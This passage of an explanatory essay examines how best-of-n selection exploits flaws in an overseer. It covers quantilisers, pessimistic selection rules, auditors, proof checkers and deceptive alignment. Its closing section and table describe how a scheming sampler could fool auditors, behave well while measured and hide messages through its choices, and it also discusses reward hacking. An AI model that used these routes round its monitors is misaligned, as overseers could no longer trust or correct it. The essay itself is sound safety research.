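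Their simple model of when this happens compares two ways to spend effort. Training can build in habits for every situation, or it can build a model that works out what to do when a situation arises. Let P be the total optimisation that training supplies, N the number of situations that need different behaviour, and x the optimisation the trained model does for itself in each. Producing a model that can do this costs f(x), and training divides what is left among the N situations. The amount available in each situation is then

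(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training favours the x that makes this largest. Suppose each bit of internal search costs 20 bits of training. With five situations, building one more bit of search takes away four bits of habit from each, so habits are better. With 1,000 situations it takes away only 0.02, so search is much better.

Applied to oversight, this suggests that a model facing one overseer with one weakness will tend to learn a habit. If every winning letter needs an exact citation, the sampler only has to learn to include one. If the letters go to many overseers with different weaknesses, a model that works out what each overseer rewards could beat one that has memorised a trick for each. The first model would represent an overseer's weakness and choose a way to exploit it, which is most of what intent requires. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on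 agents that had reasoned about how an evaluation's scorer worked, which no component of best-of-n does.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that their formula rests on many questionable assumptions, and in 2019 they did not think any existing system was a dangerous mesa-optimiser. Training usually improves a model in small steps, so it can produce an internal search only if the unfinished versions also score well. A model may learn about the overseer more easily than it develops a search, because each small fact about what earns a high score is useful by itself.

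A model can exploit its overseer on purpose without being a schemer. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment: the model must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, know roughly what training is selecting it for, and expect the threat of modification to end. A model that cares only about the score of its current letter fails the first condition. It has no reason to behave well now for the sake of later letters, so its tricks should turn up in tests as often as in use, provided the tests reward them.

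A model that met all three conditions would respond differently to further training. A bad habit affects the model's answers, so training on better answers can weaken it. A deceptively aligned model already gives the answers that training rewards, whatever its objective is. Training therefore puts little pressure on the objective, and Hubinger and colleagues expect it to become more or less fixed. If so, a schemer that grew out of selection would be considerably harder to correct than the selection that produced it.

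There is some evidence that learning an exploit in one task can make a model misbehave in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, studies models that learn to give bad code or bad advice and then misbehave far more widely. It found that learning to exploit the scoring on real coding problems, known as reward hacking, also led to deceptive behaviour. A sampler that learned false citations from winning letters might therefore become less honest about other things, though how far the finding carries over from code to letters is a guess.

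In the same work, a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code behaved well again after a little further training on correct answers, even answers on a different subject. Misalignment this easy to reverse looks more like a tendency than a fixed, hidden goal. The researchers caution that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to reverse. Good behaviour would also be weaker evidence that retraining had worked on a schemer, because a schemer has its own reasons to behave well.

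The remedy also requires answers that are actually correct. If a developer takes them from the winners of the same search, the set will include the letter about clause 14(b), which had the highest score in its pool.

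## Which safeguards work when there is no deceiver to find?

A lie detector for a language model would look for a mismatch between what the model writes and what it represents as true. It could miss the false claim about clause 14(b) in the tenant's letter, because the sampler had mixed up two clauses and the claim matched its mistaken picture of the lease. Inspecting motives wouldn't help either, because neither the sampler nor the selection rule aimed to mislead anyone.

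Inspection is more useful when it looks for features that raise an answer's score without raising its quality. A developer can reverse the earlier rescoring test by putting wrong clause numbers into correct letters. If the scores stay the same, the overseer is rewarding the look of a citation. The developer could also count how often each feature appears in random drafts and in winners. In the worked example, with pools of 100, a feature found only in fooling answers is about 95 times as common in winners as in random drafts, while features of correct answers are only three times as common. A rare but excellent argument could show the same increase as a fooling feature, so somebody still has to read the winners, but they can use the counts to decide what to check.

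Some failures are too rare to show up in any sample, so they can't be counted. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating their probability from a model's internal structure. Suppose a failure occurs only if 20 internal features are active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the failure has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too low to measure by sampling. The method doesn't depend on intent, so in principle it could estimate how often a sampler and an overseer make matching mistakes. But training on winners would make the features of an exploit occur together, and an estimate that assumed independence would then be far too low. In experiments, the method had not yet outperformed baselines that use importance sampling, which oversamples rare cases and then corrects for it.

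The Alignment Research Center also expects deceptive systems to cause catastrophes far more often than benign ones, because catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident. That is plausible for building a doomsday device, but a system could much more easily mix up two clauses of a lease by accident.

### Choosing at random from the top

Even if nobody can find all the overseer's flaws, a developer can limit how far selection exploits them. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would take the highest-scoring action, whereas a quantiliser ranks actions from a base sampler by score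 and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Let D(a) be the probability that a single draw from the sampler produces answer a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser returns it. Answers below the cut-off are never returned. Those above it keep their relative frequencies, but they now have to make up the whole distribution instead of a share q of it, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. (An answer that straddles the cut-off gains less.) Hence Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every answer. If c(a) is the harm that answer a does, and harm is never negative, then

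Σ Q(a) c(a)  ≤  (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

If the system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of drafts, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a single unscored draft. This holds whatever flaws the overseer has, even if an enemy designed them. Suppose 0.1% of drafts fool the overseer. In the worst case, all of them land in the top fraction, where they make up 1% of the top 10% or 10% of the top 1%.

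The worked example is this worst case, because fooling answers outscore all others.

| Selection rule | Correct | Visibly wrong | Fooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from top 50% | 60.0% | 39.8% | 0.2% |
| Random choice from top 30% | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Random choice from top 10% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Random choice from top 1% | 90.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Best of 10 | 96.2% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
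| Best of 100 | 90.5% | under 0.1% | 9.5% |

Best-of-n has a similar bound, since n draws can make an answer at most n times as likely. But best-of-10 returns more visibly wrong answers than a random choice from the top 10%, with the same risk of returning one that fools the overseer. Ryan Carey's online post *When to use quantilization* describes a theorem by Taylor that covers this comparison. Among all rules that make no answer more than 1/q times as likely as the sampler does, the quantiliser achieves the highest average score. A developer using a quantiliser can also rank 10,000 drafts instead of 1,000 to get a more accurate top 10%, without adding selection pressure on the overseer.

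The drawback of a quantiliser is that it passes up the best answers even when the overseer rates them correctly. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the overseer measures it perfectly. A random answer from the top 10% is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. Narrowing the choice to the top 1% raises the quantiliser's average to 2.7, and narrowing it to the top 0.1% raises it to 3.4. Each step adds less than one standard deviation of quality but multiplies the possible harm by ten.

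### What the bound assumes

The bound multiplies the harm of the base sampler, so it weakens if that sampler gets worse. If a developer had trained the sampler on its own winners for two rounds, as in the earlier example, 23% of drafts would fool the overseer, and these could fill the entire top 10%. The bound also weakens over multiple decisions. If a system writes two documents and picks each from the top 10% of drafts for that document, a particular pair can become 100 times as likely. With six documents, a particular set can become a million times as likely.

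Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the other assumptions. He defines an answer's true value as its score plus a hidden part that the score misses, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k across the sampler's answers. If the overseer sometimes overrates answers but never underrates them, the hidden part is never positive, and the quantiliser's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. For example, if the hidden harm of an unscored letter averages £2, the hidden harm of a random letter from the top 10% averages at most £20.

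The guarantee disappears if the overseer can also underrate answers without limit. A sampler might then look harmless on average because a few brilliant letters make up for some terrible ones. If the overseer scores the brilliant letters low and the terrible ones high, a quantiliser discards the brilliant ones and keeps the terrible ones. Carey shows that only plain imitation of the sampler has any guarantee in that case. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, either imitation or outright maximisation gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

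Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* derives the quantiliser in a different way. Suppose a developer knows only that the score doesn't overestimate much on average across the base sampler's actions, and an adversary may choose the true values within that limit. The best policy is then a quantiliser, or doing nothing if no quantiliser can guarantee a positive result. For the tenant, doing nothing would mean telling her to ask a lawyer.

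Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real aim. In one, virtual pinball, players can run up points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick Carey treated as unwanted. Systems that maximised the score exploited this difference in all three tasks, and the quantilisers outperformed them. But only one quantiliser, which imitated the top 1% of demonstrations in a hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, including pinball, where the theory offers a guarantee, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's quantilisers learned from a limited set of recorded games, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

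These results lend some support to the complaint in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantiliser is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. The post adds that the method takes a lot of computation for what it delivers. Finding an answer from the top 1% takes about 100 draws, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a quantiliser for choosing among letters is easy enough to build, since the developer only has to rank some drafts and pick one from near the top.

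### Tuning, penalties and pessimism

A simpler way to limit n is to choose it by experiment. The developer tries several pool sizes, has lawyers check the winners and stops where quality peaks, which is at 16 in the worked example. This method can miss rare flaws. If the lawyers check 100 winners from pools of 16, they have a 20% chance of seeing no fooling answers. Even if the developer never plans to use pools of 1,000, the lawyers would learn much more by checking 100 winners from pools of that size, because about 63 of them would be fooling.

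The developer also has to use the same n for every question. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where the downturn begins for a particular prompt. They also prove that best-of-n can fall short however well the developer tunes it, because a larger n makes it more likely both that the pool contains a good answer and that the winner exploits an error.

A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, shows how the errors grow. Let ε² be the overseer's mean squared error on single drafts, and let w be the number of times likelier selection makes an answer. Then

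average error on selected answers  ≤  √(average of w² over single drafts) × ε

For best-of-n, the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the bound rises with the square root of n. Huang and colleagues balance this against the benefit of a larger pool and find that, even with the best n, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas an ideal rule could reduce it to the order of ε. Ignoring constants, a typical error of 1% of the scale gives a loss of about 4.6%, compared with 1% under the ideal rule.

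Many developers instead penalise the system for moving away from the sampler, usually by the KL divergence. The distribution that best balances score against this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty. In the worked example, β = 0.1 gives 98.9% correct answers and 0.9% fooling ones. But the exponential makes the result very sensitive to how much the overseer overrates an answer. If fooling answers scored 2.0 instead of 1.0, they would make up 99.5% of answers under the same penalty. This sensitivity is especially worrying when the overseer's errors are heavy-tailed, which according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* favours Goodhart effects. *When to use quantilization* adds that a system with this kind of penalty may still settle on one fixed action, which may carry all the hidden harm.

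Huang and colleagues' rule, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a different penalty, the χ² divergence, which depends on the average of w². It first draws a pool of drafts and calculates a cut-off score λ. It rejects any draft that scores below λ and considers the others one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its score minus λ. It returns the first draft it accepts. Unlike a quantiliser, which treats all answers above its cut-off alike, this rule favours higher scores, but only in proportion to how far they exceed λ.

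With β = 0.1, the worked example has a cut-off of about 0.57, and 99.6% of the returned answers are correct while 0.4% are fooling. If fooling answers scored 2.0, their share would rise only to 1.4%. For a fixed β, the guarantee doesn't get worse as the pool grows, and the right β achieves the ideal dependence on ε. But the right β depends on how inaccurate the overseer is, which the developer may not know.

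In experiments with answers by Phi-3-Mini and the weakest overseer, OASST, the pessimistic rule left accuracy on school mathematics about unchanged (+0.9%, within the margin of error), while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the better overseers, the two rules were often close. Across four overseers and three tests, the pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that the rule's advantage was small because they scored answers only as right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal.

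### A second opinion

No selection rule can make up for an arbitrarily bad overseer. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove this for systems that learn from rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). For every world, they construct a second one in which good and bad states are swapped, but errors in the reward signal make the two worlds look the same to the system. The system behaves identically in both, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. Without some assumption about the errors, its worst-case loss is therefore at least half the largest possible loss.

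One safeguard depends on errors being rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* includes a quantilising agent that loses little if only a small fraction of states give false rewards. The other safeguard is to get information from elsewhere. In the paper's example, standing in the shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor, which then gives its maximum reading. If the robot can learn about a state only from the sensor reading it gets there, it cannot discover the mistake. The paper favours designs that also let the robot learn about the shower from other sources, such as stories about what people do.

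For best-of-n, the equivalent is a second judge that examines the winner but takes no part in choosing it. Suppose this auditor catches four in five fooling answers and passes every correct one. The result then depends on what the system does when the auditor rejects a winner. With pools of 10,000 drafts, almost every winner is fooling. If the system sends nothing after a rejection, 20% of tenants get a fooling letter and 80% get none, so the developer will almost certainly notice that something is wrong. If the system instead works down the ranking until a letter passes, every tenant gets a letter the auditor approved, but 86% of those letters are fooling. This happens because the auditor is now part of the selection, so the search finds letters that exploit flaws both judges share.

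The same thing can happen more slowly if a developer keeps adjusting the overseer until the auditor stops objecting. An auditor should therefore have some checks that nobody optimises against, including later evidence of what happened to the tenants. (Ofria's final fix had a similar strength, because it measured replication where the organisms actually lived.)

Another option is to use several judges from the start and take the lowest of their scores. If each of three judges is fooled by one draft in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, only one draft in a billion fools all three. If a tenth of the drafts that fool one judge also fool the other two, one draft in 10,000 fools all three. With pools of 1,000, the share of fooling winners would then fall from 63% to 9.5%, the same reduction the developer would get by cutting the pool to 100. Shared errors limit the benefit of adding judges,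 and the language models on Iyengar's panel shared many of them. According to the subtitle of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Taking the lowest score also lets a single judge's prejudice give a good letter a low score.

### Proofs and statements

Formal proof checkers come closest to an overseer without exploitable flaws. Software such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, regardless of how persuasive it looks. Unless the checker has bugs, searching through a million candidates is as safe as making a single attempt. If someone encoded the tenant's notice date and the three-month rule, no number of drafts would produce a valid derivation of 31 March.

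The formal statement can still differ from the intended one. If the encoding leaves out an amendment to the lease, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong date. The mismatch can be subtler in mathematics. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0, and someone who writes a − b for the distance between two numbers may prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

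Search can make this gap worse if the model writes the statements as well as the proofs. Suppose 1% of its statements are trivial by mistake, and the system can prove all of those but only one in 1,000 of the faithful ones. About 91% of the theorems it validly proves will then be mistaken versions. People, or at least a separate process, should therefore settle the statement before the search begins. This is practical for many mathematical problems and some software, but few people could formally define good advice to a tenant.

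### Should anyone build a search for high grades?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks that patching the grader is a mistake because he objects to the underlying design, in which an "actor" looks for plans that a "grader" will rate as highly as possible. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child values hard work, while the other values whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work. As the second child gets cleverer, he discovers her blind spots. For instance, she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives better marks to plans that involve time near him. Eventually the child looks for an argument that has nothing to do with school but is so persuasive that she gives it the highest possible rating.

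Turner argues, roughly, that any grader people can build will give some plans undeserved high grades, and that a system that aims only for high grades has a reason to look for those plans. On this view, a more capable system will find more of them, and making the grader smarter still leaves the grader and the system working against each other. He adds that the problem seems just as bad for simple goals, such as making diamonds, as for human values, which suggests that the fault lies with the design rather than with any particular goal. He also asks where a suitable base distribution for quantilisers would come from, and whether any cut-off would leave mostly plans that really make diamonds.

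One objection is that useful systems need this kind of search. Christiano thought a competitive system would have to compare many actions by their estimated value, and the worked example supports him, since choosing from 16 drafts raises accuracy from 30% to 98%. Turner accepts some comparison. He says that a person who considers five plans for a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not optimising for grades in Turner's sense, and that the errors from choosing among a few ordinary plans tend to be small. He objects to systems whose main or only aim is the grade, and to systems that search an enormous space of plans for the one with the highest grade.

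Best-of-n falls between these. The sampler generates drafts without using grades, and the selection rule then chooses among them by grade alone. A developer who took Turner's advice would put more effort into the sampler and less into the search. If 90% of drafts were correct and only 0.01% fooled the overseer, the best of three would be correct 99.9% of the time, so there would be little reason to draw a thousand.

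But somebody has to train that better sampler, and training usually rewards answers that an overseer likes. Turner's criticism is about what the finished system searches for, and he allows using a grader in training to instil the right values. His proposal could therefore remove the pressure during use but leave much of it in training.

### A game against hidden choices

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed using randomness against a different danger. Many tasks have many equally good answers, and a misaligned system could choose among them to serve its own purposes. It might always pick the version of a program that is slightly easier to attack, or hide a message in its choices. If it writes 20 letters and each has eight equally good versions, its choices can carry 60 bits of hidden information without lowering any score. The researchers call this the exploitable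 search problem, and an "unexploitable search" is meant to leave such choices to chance.

The proposal is a game between two players:

1. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice, without seeing the test, gives an answer.
3. If the test doesn't flag her answer, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer with a similar score that the test doesn't flag.

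Suppose four letters are equally good. If Alice always sends the third, Bob picks a test that flags only the third and offers the first instead. Her best defence is to choose at random, so that Bob catches her only a quarter of the time. If computing power is unlimited and the score marks each answer only as good or bad, then in the only equilibrium Alice is equally likely to choose any of the top-scoring answers. The researchers also assume that each harmful answer has a harmless counterpart that scores about as well, such as the same program without the security hole. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are harmless.

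One commenter objected that half is not nearly enough, and that the game could make a good system worse. If Bob has a test that flags harmful answers, he can reverse it to flag harmless ones. Against an Alice who always behaves well, he could use the reversed test and win by producing a harmful answer with the same score. Alice would then have to be harmful about half the time to avoid losing, even if she had no wish to be. The commenter saw no way to reduce the share of harmful answers from a half to nearly zero.

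One of the researchers replied that Bob would usually do better with narrower tests, and that the game might still achieve the weaker aim of stopping the flaws in many answers from serving the same purpose. The commenter preferred to penalise the system for departing from what a capable person would write next, which would directly push it away from strange answers. The researcher pointed out that this needs a supply of people able to continue the work, and that it ties the system to human ability. According to the original proposal, nobody knows whether the game works for players with limited computing power. With unlimited power, the game only reproduces what an ideal method for maximising randomness would do.

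The game doesn't help the tenant, because it treats the score as a sound measure of quality and randomises among the answers that score highest. In the worked example, only the fooling answers score 1.0, so an even choice among the top-scoring answers would always send her bad advice. A blind sampler also has no hidden choices for the game to break up, because it draws each pool independently.

### What if the sampler is a schemer?

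A developer can rarely be sure that the sampler isn't scheming, so it matters which of these safeguards would still work if it were. Broadly, limits on selection depend on how the sampler has behaved so far, and a schemer can change its behaviour. Better evaluation examines the answer itself, so it can catch a bad answer whether or not the sampler intended to deceive.

| Safeguard | Against a blind search | Against a schemer that writes the drafts |
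|---|---|---|
| Lie detection and inspection of motives | No | Possibly, if it represents its plan in a recognisable form |
| Counting features that win | Yes, for flaws that appear in the sample | Weak, since it can vary its tricks |
| Choosing n by experiment | Yes, for flaws the sampler hits often | No |
| Quantiliser or pessimistic rule | Yes, if unscored drafts are mostly sound | No |
| Separate auditor or several judges | Yes, for flaws they don't share | Partly, if it can't predict their judgments |
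| Formal proof checker | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes, if it has no influence on the statement |
| Training the sampler instead of searching | Partly, since training also selects | No, if it can pretend to be trained |
| Unexploitable search | No | Designed for this, but unproven |

Suppose a schemer keeps its fooling rate at 0.1% while the developer measures it, then raises it to 10% on questions it recognises as important. The quantiliser's bound still holds for the drafts the schemer actually writes. But a developer who set the quantiliser to the top 10% of drafts, expecting at most 1% of answers to be fooling ones, could get only fooling answers. The auditor who catches four fooling answers in five may also do worse, because a schemer can deliberately write the kind that the auditor misses.

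Security amplification belongs with better evaluation because it aims to make inputs that fool the overseer harder to find, whether or not the search is deliberate. Proof checking is the strongest safeguard in the table because a schemer gains nothing from knowing exactly how the checker works. Developers have to rely on auditors for advice about leases, and a schemer can exploit any single flaw it can predict in them, while a blind search has to hit a flaw by chance as it samples.
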